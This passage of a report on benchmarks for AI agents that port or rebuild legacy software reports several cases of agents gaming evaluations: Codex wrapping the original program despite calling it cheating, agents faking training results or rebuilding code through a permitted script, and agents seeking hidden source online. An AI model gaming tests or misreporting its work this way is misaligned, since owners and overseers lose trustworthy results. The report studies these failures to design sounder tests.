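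Random sampling has limits too. The bound applies only to the period sampled and to differences the comparison can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* questions how thorough the detection methods were in any trial that reports no harm, and a comparison that skips creation times similarly can't detect differences in them. Rare but important cases need their own sample. If the insurer replays 300 payments large enough to trigger the hold and all of them agree, the bound for such payments is 1 percent, however many small claims it has also replayed. Once the agent has seen a sample and fixed its code to match, the bound no longer holds for that sample, and the tester has to draw a new one.

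### Whether the agent may write the tests

A system of 400,000 lines needs thousands of tests. Writing them by hand could take more work than the port, but agents can write them with little human effort. Letting a model grade its own work is also less of a concern here, because the expected outputs come from the original system and the agent chooses only the inputs.

Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour. Their 520 runs produced 88 ports that passed every recorded check and that a separate review accepted as genuine. They then gave six other agents an hour each to write a test showing that the port behaved differently from the original. The test had to pass on the original and fail on the port three times in a row. The agents found such a test for 60 of the 88 ports, taking a median of 17 minutes when they succeeded. In one program that reads the YAML data format, the original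 accepts a comma before the fractions of a second in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, but the port treated such a value as ordinary text, and the recorded checks did not cover this case.

The arguments against agent-written tests apply when an agent tests its own port. If the agent did not notice that the old program accepts a comma, neither its port nor its tests will cover that case. Its tests can also pass for the wrong reasons, and the agents in Legacy-Bench rarely noticed when they had failed. An agent under pressure to finish also has a reason to choose easy inputs, and an agent that knows which tests will be used to score it can write code just to pass them.

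The agent should therefore be free to write as many tests as it likes for its own use, since good work includes good tests. The score should come from hidden tests written by a different agent or a person, with expected answers recorded from the original system. Keeping the two roles separate may matter more than using a different model for each. Hong and colleagues' test writers broke 33.9 percent of the ports written by models of their own family and 34.3 percent of the others, so they showed no sign of favoring their own family.

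The test writer's ability matters far more. Two of the six agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and broke more than half of the ports, while each of the other four broke about a quarter. Without those two, 46 ports would have survived instead of 28. A tester who reports that a port survived a search should state which models searched and for how long, because a stronger model may later break the same port.

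## Moving a whole system to a new language, framework or platform

An agent could "port" the insurer's claims system by putting a small program on the new platform that forwards every claim to the old servers. Its answers would all match the recorded ones because the old program would still be producing them, but the insurer would still depend on servers that are about to lose support. A test of a port must therefore check both that the behaviour is the same and that the old stack is gone.

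### Why an untouched system gets full marks

When an agent ports a system, the tests take their expected answers from the original, so an agent that hands the code back unchanged scores 100 percent. Adding more tests doesn't help, since the original passes those too. Bug-fix benchmarks avoid this problem because at least one test fails before the fix, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. Hong and colleagues call the problem "blindness" and designed SWE Refactor Bench, published in August 2026, to detect it.

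Agents sometimes run or copy existing software instead of translating it. In a trial with ten projects for *RepoMod-Bench*, researchers at Modelcode AI gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex no rule against this, and Codex passed 99.5 percent of the tests. It translated only three of the projects. For five others, its port was a small program that ran the original, and for the remaining two it relied on outside libraries or copied in an existing project. Codex's log for jq, a data-processing tool written in C, shows that it considered running the existing program, remarked that this "feels like cheating", and did it anyway on the grounds that users might accept it given the time constraints. Anthropic's Claude Code attempted genuine translations of nine projects and got lower scores.

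The researchers then added an instruction banning wrappers, with a score of zero as the penalty, and report that the shortcuts stopped. Testers should include such a rule because it is easy to add, but someone still has to check that the agent followed it.

Hong and colleagues require a port to meet two conditions. The migration condition requires that the new stack builds the delivered software and that the old stack is absent from both the repository and everything the build uses. The preservation condition requires everything observable about the new software to match the original. For a web service, this means the responses, and for a library, it includes the list of functions that other programs can call.

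### Twenty ports in three stages

The benchmark has 20 open-source projects, each with one port to carry out. Hong and colleagues first picked migrations that a maintainer would consider overdue, then looked for projects in which each migration was the entire task.

| What changes | Example | Ports | Lines in the original | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | C to Rust | 7 | 4,400 to 39,800 | 12 to 30 hours |
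| Framework | Vue to React | 7 | 800 to 94,800 | 6 to 16 hours |
| Host platform | Unix and Windows to WebAssembly | 3 | 16,000 to 358,000 | 6 to 10 hours |
| Build tools | Maven to Gradle | 3 | 19,000 to 78,800 | 6 hours |

The agent gets the source code, the tools for both the old and new stacks, and written requirements. It has no network access except to its own model, so it can't download an existing port. The testers reduce the project's history to a single entry, because the full log might contain details of an earlier migration. The agent can build and run the original as often as it likes, but it can't access the scoring material, which is on a separate machine image.

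Scoring begins with the migration audit, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new code and answers five to ten questions about the port. For cmark, a C library that converts Markdown text to other formats, the questions include whether the build still compiles any C, whether the port links to a prebuilt copy of the original, and whether the version under test is the one users would get by default. The model answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. It must cite evidence for every failure, and a port that fails even one question scores zero.

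A port must then pass every recorded check for its project, out of 130,118 across all projects. The six agents then write tests to try to break the ports that pass. Five search assigned areas and the sixth searches wherever it likes, and a suspected fault counts only if an agent supports it with a test that runs. One such test exposed a fault in the port of ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. The original cuts the label that describes an upload's format at the first space or semicolon. The port cut it only at a semicolon, so an upload with an extra space in its label went to the wrong routine. Nobody had written a check for this because the behaviour came from the old framework and the benchmark's designers didn't know about it.

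A port that fails the audit or any recorded check scores 0. Otherwise its score is

S = 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6,

where s is the number of verifying agents that found no difference. If a port passes the audit and every check, and four of the six agents find nothing, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8. The benchmark reports the average over all ports, multiplied by 100.

This formula penalizes a fault more heavily if a recorded check finds it than if an agent does. A port that fails one recorded check scores 0, while a port that all six agents break still scores 0.4. Because broken ports can earn partial credit, an average of 47 doesn't mean that 47 percent of the ports succeeded. Hong and colleagues therefore also count accepted ports, those that survived all six agents, and this count is easier to interpret.

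### Where the 520 runs failed

Eight models took part. Some ran at several effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, so there were 26 configurations. Each attempted every port once.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one recorded check | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every recorded check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one recorded check | 252 |
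| Passed both, but a verifying agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

In total, 340 runs passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every check, and 28 of those were also accepted by all the verifying agents. Thirteen of the 20 ports had no accepted version from any model. If only the recorded checks had counted, 118 runs would have had perfect scores, more than four times the number accepted.

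Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 47.0, at its second-highest effort level. It cost about $75 per port, and five of its 20 ports were accepted. At its highest effort level it scored only 31.0, with three ports accepted, and cost slightly less. GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models, scoring 28.5 at its highest effort level for about $144 per port.

Some of the gap between effort levels is probably luck, since each configuration had only one attempt per port and a single port is worth up to five points. The best score among 26 configurations also tends to overstate a model's ability. Averaged over its five effort levels, Opus 5 scored 32.3, with 16 accepted ports in 100 runs. It was still far ahead of the other models, which together produced 12 accepted ports in 420 runs. The results don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which appear in the Vals AI results from October, and newer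 models may well do better.

Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the recorded checks, but only 26 percent passed all of them. Eighteen runs failed exactly one check. Five models ported the build tools of PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library, and each passed 380 of 381 checks. All five left the package's long description empty, so the library's page on Python's public package index would have been blank.

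Scores also varied with the kind of port, averaging 31.4 for build tools, 17.2 for host platforms, 12.0 for frameworks and 5.6 for languages. Changing build tools leaves most of the product's own code unchanged, while changing languages replaces all of it. However, among ports that passed every recorded check, build-tool ports were the least likely to pass the agents' verification too (6 of 34 did, compared with 14 of 25 framework ports). Hong and colleagues think the recorded checks catch most mistakes in rewritten product code, so fewer bad ports reach the agents when the port rewrites that code.

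The scores behind these averages vary widely. The three build-tool ports, for example, scored 64.6, 25.4 and 4.2. With only three ports in a category, another choice of projects could change the order of the averages. The low result for languages is better supported. Only four of 182 language runs were accepted, and three of them went from JavaScript to TypeScript, which extends JavaScript. The fourth went from Go to Zig. No model produced an accepted port from C to Rust or Java, from Python to Go, from JavaScript to Rust or from C++ to C#. This is the closest evidence the insurer has if it wants to change languages, and the largest of these projects is a tenth the size of its system.

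### How far to trust the audit

In five runs, the port of cmark passed all 4,184 recorded checks but failed the audit. These ports met seven of the eight criteria, including the removal of C from the build, and failed only the requirement that Rust be the real implementation. The auditing model found that the new code followed the C statement by statement. The code also kept the manual memory management, although avoiding it is a main reason to move to Rust. Hong and colleagues count these five among the 30 runs that preserved behaviour "by skipping the migration". That description is too harsh, because an agent had rewritten the code in another language.

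Whether such a port deserves a zero depends on why the owner wanted it. It failed if the aim was memory safety, but largely succeeded if the aim was to stop depending on C tools. Mistral abandoned its first port of the reservoir simulator for a similar reason. A tester who wants more than a literal translation should say so in the agent's instructions and make it an audit question.

The audit is fairly consistent. The model's three answers agreed on 96.3 percent of the 3,536 questions it judged. But a port fails the audit if it fails a single question, so the remaining disagreements can change its result. Of the 340 passes, 35 depended on at least one two-to-one vote.

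Two outside researchers also judged 156 runs using the same questions, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 140. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795. In 14 of the 16 disagreements the model was stricter than the researcher, but 12 of those 14 ports had also failed recorded checks. The audit therefore wrongly rejected at most two ports in this sample that had passed every check. For cmark, the model and researchers disagreed on one run of 26, so the researchers also rejected at least four of the five literal translations.

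This is good evidence that the model applies the questions as a person would, but not that the questions are the right ones, since the researchers used them too. Each researcher judged different projects, so the comparison does not show how often two people would disagree. A tester with a single port to judge could have two engineers answer the questions separately, which would take far less time than the port itself.

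### Whether size explains the failures

*RepoMod-Bench* tests agents on 21 projects with 1.6 million lines in total, using 11,616 hidden tests. Pass rates averaged 91.3 percent for projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9 percent for those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3 percent for those above 50,000. This fall suggests that size itself causes the agents to fail.

The 91.3 percent for small projects is weak evidence because it comes from only three projects. The largest has 2,500 lines, so the figure is a poor guide to how a system of 8,000 lines would fare. C++ accounts for little of the fall among large projects. All six C++ projects are large, and C++ may be harder to translate, but they averaged 12.8 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for the other six large projects.

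A better test is to compare projects that move between the same two languages. Each pass rate below is an average across the four agent setups.

| Languages | Project | Lines | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to Go | bcal, a byte calculator | 2,500 | 99.0% |
| C to Go | jq, a data processor | 147,000 | 26.9% |
| Rust to Go | tokei, a line counter | 10,100 | 72.6% |
| Rust to Go | lightningcss, a style sheet tool | 61,700 | 25.2% |
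| Go to Rust | jmespath, a query language | 19,300 | 99.95% |
| Go to Rust | gitleaks, a secret scanner | 22,400 | 48.6% |
| Go to Rust | hugo, a website generator | 122,000 | 25.7% |
| Go to Rust | pdfcpu, a PDF processor | 160,000 | 20.6% |

The larger project did worse in every pair, so language alone can't explain the fall, but neither can size alone. Most of the drop from jmespath to gitleaks came from a single incompatibility between Go's and Rust's rules for text patterns. The two setups that used GPT-5.2 passed less than 6 percent of the gitleaks tests, while the two that used Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90 percent. The web client httpie-xh averaged 35.1 percent, though it is almost exactly as long as jmespath.

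Agents overlook more functionality in larger projects. They had four hours per project but stopped after an average of 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the setup, so most of them were not limited by time. One agent translated hugo's 122,000 lines into 1,059. Agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of the more than 52 commands in the to-do program taskwarrior. *RepoMod-Bench* attributes this to poor planning, as the agents did not work out how much there was to do before they started.

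An earlier experiment on ten of the projects supports this explanation. The researchers ran Claude Code five times in a row on the same workspace, so that each session could build on the last. The tokei port was nearly complete, and its pass rate rose from 7.6 to 96.4 percent after the agent fixed one critical bug. Most of the taskwarrior port was missing, and its pass rate rose only from 19.9 to 21.1 percent.

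Larger programs are also more likely to contain something specialised. The calculator qalculate can do symbolic algebra, but none of the agents got much beyond ordinary arithmetic. An agent porting the insurer's system would need to understand how actuaries calculate reserves, even if that part of the code is short.

The difficulty of a migration depends less on the number of lines in the repository than on how much behaviour the agent has to recreate. In SWE Refactor Bench, changing the build tools for PyCryptodome, a library of 78,839 lines, scored 64.6 because the agent could leave nearly all of the code as it was. Replacing the framework of a 2,455-line web service scored 0. For the insurer, a new language would mean recreating the behaviour of all 400,000 lines, while a new host might affect only the code that deals with files, scheduling and the network. A tester should report the size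 of both the whole system and the part that had to change.

### Small framework ports and version upgrades

Framework ports can fail even when the program is small. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested ports of Java business applications between three frameworks, Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Experts wrote each of 34 applications in all three frameworks, which gave 204 possible ports. A typical port changes about 370 lines in 11 files. Five agents attempted each port, and only one port passed all its tests.

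A framework does work that doesn't appear in the application's code. In one example from Pavuluri and colleagues, three lines of a Spring program become 14 in Jakarta EE, and the port also needs new configuration files and database queries that Spring had generated automatically. A mistake in any of these may not show until the program runs. For the five larger applications, 87 percent of the ports by Claude Opus 4.6 compiled, 40 percent started, and the pass rate on the behavioural tests was 12 percent. A vendor's claim that its agent's ported code compiles is therefore very weak evidence that the port works. The results are from May 2026, and several companies have since replaced the models tested.

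Upgrading to a newer version of the same language is a narrower job. Pavuluri and colleagues describe two benchmarks, MigrationBench and FreshBrew, as mainly testing upgrades from old to newer versions of Java, which leave the program's framework and structure largely unchanged. MigrationBench starts from Java 8 and moves to version 17 or 21. A good score on either benchmark shows that an agent can handle removed features and outdated libraries, but not that it can move the insurer's claims system to a different stack.

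### Running the port on the real target

*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ports that change the hardware as well as the code. The agents had to move 20 machine-learning projects from the PyTorch software library on NVIDIA chips to the JAX library on Google chips. Each agent started on a machine with no machine-learning software installed. To pass, the ported project had to train a model from scratch and reach the original's result within a tolerance. The agents did not know which result the graders would check.

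Claude Opus 5 passed 15 of the 20 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine, and the other five agents passed between one and eight. Opus cost $92 per project. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed eight at $1.90 per project, so it cost much less per success than Opus.

The grading had to be checked here too. Of 102 results that reached the target number, model judges rejected 56. In one port, the agent had written the published number into the results next to the port's own number, and in another it had measured the model's accuracy on its training data. Not all of the 56 were attempts to fake a result. An agent that failed at first could learn which experiment counted and try again, but it could change only the script that started the program. In 21 cases, the judges rejected the second attempt because the agent had used that script to rebuild the rest of the code.

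Cai and colleagues also checked whether the original code could reach its own target. The documentation of makemore, a small program that generates names, gives an error of about 1.92 (lower is better). The unmodified code averaged 1.989 over eight runs, so it would have failed a target based on the documentation. The insurer's existing system could fail in the same way if the expected answers came from a manual instead of from the running system.

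In an earlier version of the test, the new code ran on the same kind of chip as the old code. GPT-5.5 fully passed 11 of 12 projects and met 116 of the 117 individual checks. Cai and colleagues contrast this result with an average of 31 percent in the final benchmark and conclude that the difficulty lies in changing both software and hardware. The comparison is rougher than they suggest, because the models, projects and checks were all different and the average includes several weak agents. Opus achieved 75 percent, which is much closer to 11 out of 12.

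The agents' habits may be the more useful finding. Before submitting a port, Opus ran the original experiment to the end on the new machine and compared its result with the published one. On one project, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a full run would take a few hours and submitted without doing it. The insurer's agent will also have to choose whether to run the overnight calculations in full before submitting. The tester should give it the real target servers and enough budget to run a whole night's work on them, and see whether it does.

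### Ports with missing parts

A port can contain none of the old stack and pass every recorded check, yet still be missing some of the original's functions. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a "silently unfinished port" in *CodeMeepo*. If no test covers the insurer's year-end tax statements, for example, an agent could leave them out or put in an empty routine with the right name, and nobody would notice until January. *CodeMeepo* therefore adds a coverage condition, which requires every part of the original within the agreed scope to have a counterpart that really does the work. Tests are still needed to check that the counterparts behave correctly.

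Their harness divides a port into milestones. After each one, it reruns the tests from all the earlier milestones so new work can't break old work unnoticed. Once the last milestone is done, an agent that cannot edit the code compares the parts of the old and new systems, and every gap it finds becomes a new milestone. Fixed rules determine when the run ends, so an agent can't end it early by announcing that it has finished.

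This addresses the early stopping that hurt agents on the large projects in *RepoMod-Bench*. The harness passed 1,166 of 1,180 tests on ports from Java to Python, while a competing harness with the same model passed 1,029. It also passed all 63 tests on ports from C to Rust, compared with 47 for the competitor, and all 105 on a background program in production use, compared with 53.

However, while the agents work, they get reports on how many acceptance tests failed and what seems to be wrong, though they do not see the tests themselves. Habibi and colleagues accept that this can leak expected answers, and they treat a pass as evidence rather than proof. Such scores are not comparable with scores on tests that give the agent no feedback. The harness also decides when the work is finished, although a whole-codebase test is partly meant to measure whether the agent can judge that itself. A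 tester who uses a similar harness should credit the result to the model and harness together.

### All-or-nothing scoring or partial credit

Hong and colleagues give no credit to a port that fails even one recorded check, because they want a replacement that users can adopt without noticing the change. If a library gets one answer in a thousand wrong, the 999 correct answers don't help a program that needs the other one.

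Average pass rates can also hide differences in the number of accepted ports, which matters more to an owner. Claude Opus 5 passed an average of 92.5 percent of the checks at low effort and produced two accepted ports. At its best setting, it averaged 92.8 percent and produced five. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 90.7 percent and produced none. These averages include runs that failed the audit, so a run in which the agent ported nothing could still raise the average.

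Under all-or-nothing scoring, PyCryptodome's blank description counts as much as a fault in the encryption, although a maintainer could fix the description in minutes. A port that misses one check also gets the same zero as one that doesn't start, so the scores can't show whether models are getting closer to solving the 13 unsolved ports.

It is also stricter for projects with more checks. If every check had an independent 0.01 percent chance of failing, a port would pass all 21,769 checks in the benchmark's largest suite about 11 percent of the time, and all 113 of GraphHopper's checks about 99 percent of the time. Real checks tend to fail in groups rather than independently. No model produced an accepted GraphHopper port, so other difficulties clearly matter more than the number of checks. Still, a tester who adds thousands of checks to a suite should expect fewer perfect scores from equally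 good ports.

Partial credit does not measure the remaining work either. In *RepoMod-Bench*, one translation of tokei failed 96 percent of its tests because its line counts were off by one. A translation of taskwarrior had a higher pass rate but lacked most of the program. An owner would much rather have the tokei translation, since one correction would fix most of it.

The two kinds of score suit different claims. A single confirmed difference refutes the claim that a port can replace the original, unless the tester agreed to that difference before the run. For comparing models over time, reporting how many ports reach each of several levels is more informative. In SWE Refactor Bench, for example, 36 percent of the runs that passed the audit also passed at least 99.9 percent of the checks, a level between the two already given.

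Whichever score the tester uses, the report should group the failed checks by cause. If the insurer's port fails 400 checks, the insurer needs to know whether they come from one wrong date format or from 400 separate mistakes, and whether any of the failures changes a payment.

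## Rebuilding a program without seeing its source code

Suppose the insurer's claims system sends the details of every damaged car to a separate program that estimates the repair cost. The supplier that wrote the program in 2011 has closed, so the insurer has a working copy and a manual but no source code. An agent replacing the program can enter details of cars and read the estimates. It must then write a new program that gives the same estimates.

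Researchers also set this task with programs whose source code exists but is withheld from the agent. The agent then has to choose the program's structure itself, and a large program takes it hours or days to rebuild. The task doesn't test reading old code or working within a structure that somebody else chose, which make up much of the insurer's main port. A good result is evidence of planning and persistence, but only weak evidence that the agent could maintain a legacy codebase.

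Rebuilding is harder than porting in one respect, because an agent that can't read the code may not suspect that a rule exists. An agent porting the payment code can read the rule that holds large payments for two days, but one rebuilding it sees the hold only if it tries a large enough payment and checks the date. If one payment in 500 is above the limit, 100 random payments will all fall within it about 82 percent of the time. Once the agent has seen a hold, it can easily find the limit by halving the range with each payment, which takes about 27 more payments to locate any limit up to $1 million to the nearest cent.

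### Twenty-five programs and an exact match

MirrorCode is a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems do complex tasks on their own. Rein (2026) announced it in *MirrorCode* in April, and the full version followed in June. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics.

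The agent can run the original program with any input but cannot read its file. It also gets the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source or download libraries to do the work. According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, some taken from the original's test suite, some drawn from real data and some generated with a model's help. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

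The agent can score its work on the visible tests as often as it likes. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Scoring happens on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program, so a program that just calls the original would fail. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version of the benchmark.

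Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 26, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56 percent. GPT-5.5 solved 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Newer models have since replaced all three. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a more favorable figure from the same study: 17 of the 25 programs, or 68 percent, had at least one perfect run. That figure takes the best result from all the runs, so an owner who pays for one run by one model should expect something closer to the solve rate. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the leading model, but the numbers he quotes are from Epoch AI and METR.

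Scores on Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard are not comparable with the 56 percent, because the leaderboard drops the small programs, which are the easiest, and allows ten times as many tokens per attempt on medium ones. Models rebuild the other 15 programs in two languages each, usually Go and the less common Ada, which gives 30 tasks. They get three attempts per task, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The launch study used all 25 programs and up to six languages, with no time limit and a cap of 1 billion tokens per attempt except on the large programs.

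### The gotree run and the human estimate

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing on an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. They did not solve the task under MirrorCode's rule, but Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

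Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. This is a judgement ("we believe"), not a measured time. At 40 hours a week, the estimate comes to 80 to 680 hours, which makes the agent between 6 and 49 times faster. The estimate is for rebuilding gotree without seeing its source code. An engineer who could read the source would probably need less time, so a tester shouldn't use the figure to estimate how much human work an AI would save on an ordinary port.

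Other benchmarks of this kind have no firmer basis for their estimates of how long the work would take people. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ran no formal study with people for *ProgramBench*. They guessed that an average program would take a person or team days, weeks or months, based on its size, history and range of functions.

A single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human intervention. Epoch AI cites the run as an example of the large budgets it allows, not as a successful rebuild. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped the run early.

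Accounts differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. Clark quotes the study as reporting that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, while The Decoder writes that every model failed on all the large tasks. Both may be right if the study counted a near-perfect version of pkl as rebuilt, as it did with gotree, or if it did not group programs by line count.

Line counts can mislead. Clark lists a target called qsv_select at 87,000 lines, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The count presumably covers the whole toolkit that the command belongs to. If the agent had to reproduce only that command, saying that it rebuilt an 87,000-line program would greatly overstate what it did.

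### Memory and easy programs

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on others that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but was not the main cause, and expects the models' abilities to carry over to code they have not seen.

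The comparison supports the cautious part of that conclusion better than it supports the expectation. Models may remember famous programs best, but those programs may also be large and hard to rebuild, so models could fail on them even if memory helped with every one. A clearer test would compare memorised and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty.

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's launch announcement objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time without planning much architecture. The objection fits gotree quite well, since many of its commands could be written separately, but it fits pkl less well because the parts of a programming language have to work together. The tester can check whether it also applies to the repair-cost program. If an agent could split that program into forty independent calculations, rebuilding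 it would not test planning much.

### Two hundred programs and no visible tests

*ProgramBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers mostly at Meta, sets the same kind of task for 200 programs. They range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, with a median of 8,635 lines. The agent gets the documentation and a program it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. It chooses the language and structure itself and never sees the tests.

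An agent with access to the source wrote most of the tests, repeatedly adding more where code coverage showed gaps. The researchers discarded tests that the original program did not pass every time and tests that a dummy program could pass. The finished suites contain 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per program. In a sample of the programs, the suites ran an average of 79.7 percent of the lines, compared with 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests. One test for the compression tool zstd changes a single byte in a compressed file and checks that the program detects the damage.

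The researchers checked whether the tests covered behaviour that only a reader of the source would know about, which might be unfair. They found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. They also reviewed all 200 programs and found none with a supported function that the documentation and other available materials left out entirely. Old in-house software rarely comes with such complete materials, so an agent rebuilding the insurer's repair-cost program would have less to go on.

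None of the nine models in the original study fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3 percent). Its average pass rate was 73.8 percent on the easy programs and 25.0 percent on the hard ones.

A complete rebuild followed within a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported on May 12 that GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt a program at each of its top two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, a secondary account, identifies the program as cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. It also reports that GPT-5.5 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 26 programs, or 13 percent of the benchmark, compared with 0.5 percent fully rebuilt.

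Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a September results page, includes a score of 7.00 percent that appears to be for ProgramBench. The 1.81-point margin of error matches what 200 pass-or-fail results would produce. If the score counts complete rebuilds, the model rebuilt 14 programs. Vals AI ran the model at its maximum effort setting, while the original study used each provider's default settings, so the rise from that study's zero does not measure model improvement alone.

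There is also some doubt about which model earns such scores. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives the earlier Claude Fable 5 a "fallback rate" of 100 percent on ProgramBench. This apparently means Anthropic's safeguards passed every task to a weaker model. ProgramBench's instructions call the task reverse engineering, which may trigger the safeguards. A tester should ask the provider which model did the work.

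Cheating is a further problem. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access as an experiment, their judges, nine language models, flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36 percent of the programs, mostly for finding the source code. For the three stronger agents, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks, for example over whether an agent may read the code of a library that the original program uses. The researchers decided that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has since written about agents gaming the test even without internet access.

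### Working from a written standard

When a program follows a published standard, an agent could rebuild it from that document without running the original program. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 22 tasks, such as reading web pages, decoding zip files and checking the grammar of Python programs. Each task needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The agents had to write in MoonBit, a new language with little public code to remember or copy.

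GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both solved all six easy tasks, but of the eight hard ones, GPT-5.3-Codex solved five and Claude Opus 4.6 solved four. The agents had some help. The benchmark specifies the names and types of the functions that other programs call, which settles part of the design. An agent can also submit its work repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed the hidden tests, so it doesn't have to judge when it has finished.

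| | MirrorCode (launch study) | ProgramBench | SWE-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Program, documentation, example tests | Program, documentation | Written standard, fixed interface, example tests |
| Tasks | 25 programs | 200 programs | 22 programs |
| Share of tests visible | 66% on average | None | 10% |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | None |
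| Best share solved at publication | 56% | 0% | 86% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench, although the tasks look almost the same. The choice of programs may partly explain the gap. Yang and colleagues note that the four programs in MirrorCode's preliminary version were hand-picked as feasible for a human engineer, whereas ProgramBench accepts any behaviour that is observable and repeatable.

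Another likely reason is that MirrorCode's agents can see which tests they fail. In ProgramBench, agents ended their own runs 98.1 percent of the time. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only $3.81 per program, and GPT-5.4 issued a median of 17 commands. Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between a run's cost and its pass rate, and concluded that the limits had not held the models back. That may be true of runs the agents chose to end, but those runs don't show what the same agents would have achieved if they had kept working from a list of failing tests.

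One SWE-AGI task, on the grammar of JavaScript, suggests that persistence can matter a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after 45 minutes and passed 108 of 618 tests. The older GPT-5.2-Codex was still working after 42 hours, when the researchers scored a snapshot of its work that passed 604.

ProgramBench is closer to the insurer's situation. Nobody would give the agent a list of failing tests for the repair-cost program, so it would have to create its own comparisons between the new version and the old one and decide when it had made enough.

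### The last few percent

Runs that fail a MirrorCode task usually still pass at least 90 percent of its tests, according to The Decoder. For four of the eight programs that no run solved, at least one run passed more than 99 percent of the tests. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that verifies email senders.

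Near-misses often come from small mistakes. Opus 4.7's version of cmatrix failed 19 tests because of two bugs, one of which made it treat capital and small letters in colour names as different. In SWE-AGI, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 344 of 345 tests for the YAML data format. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to rarely used requirements, unusual sequences of input, or code that is too slow.

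Yang and colleagues are less willing to treat a program with a high pass rate as nearly finished. They warn that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of the program works. Either view can be right, depending on what caused the failure. The cmatrix failures look like they would take minutes to fix, but if the repair-cost program gives one wrong estimate because the agent never discovered that prices depend on the region, the agent may have to rewrite every calculation.

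Finding the remaining faults is also harder without the source. If an agent knows a test has failed, it can run the original program with similar inputs until it sees the pattern. But once its version passes every test it thought to try, it doesn't know which inputs to investigate, and the missing rule may affect only one input in ten thousand.

### Whether the new code is any good

All three benchmarks score only behaviour, but Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of the new code with that of the originals, using 207 runs that passed at least 75 percent of their tests. The new programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Programs written by the four models they examined more closely had 10 to 29 percent as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer on average.

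The researchers describe this as a preference for monolithic code, and a few long functions can be hard to change safely. But some of the difference in length has other causes. A program that fails up to a quarter of its tests may be short because parts are missing, and models often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C. Nobody modified the new programs in the study, so it doesn't show whether they are harder to maintain.

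SWE-AGI offers a cleaner comparison because every solution is in the same language and many pass every test. For zip files, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 1,258 lines for about $11, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10,530 lines for $1,017. Both solutions passed all 1,089 tests, but the owner of the longer one would have more than eight times as much code to maintain, which the score doesn't measure.

ProgramBench also does not measure running time or memory, so a rebuilt program could get full marks even if it ran many times slower than the original.

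The agents themselves have to work with the code they write. On SWE-AGI's hard tasks, the four main models spent 41 to 65 percent of their logged actions reading and searching code. They started with little more than an interface, so most of the code they read was probably their own.

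## Changing a design trade-off

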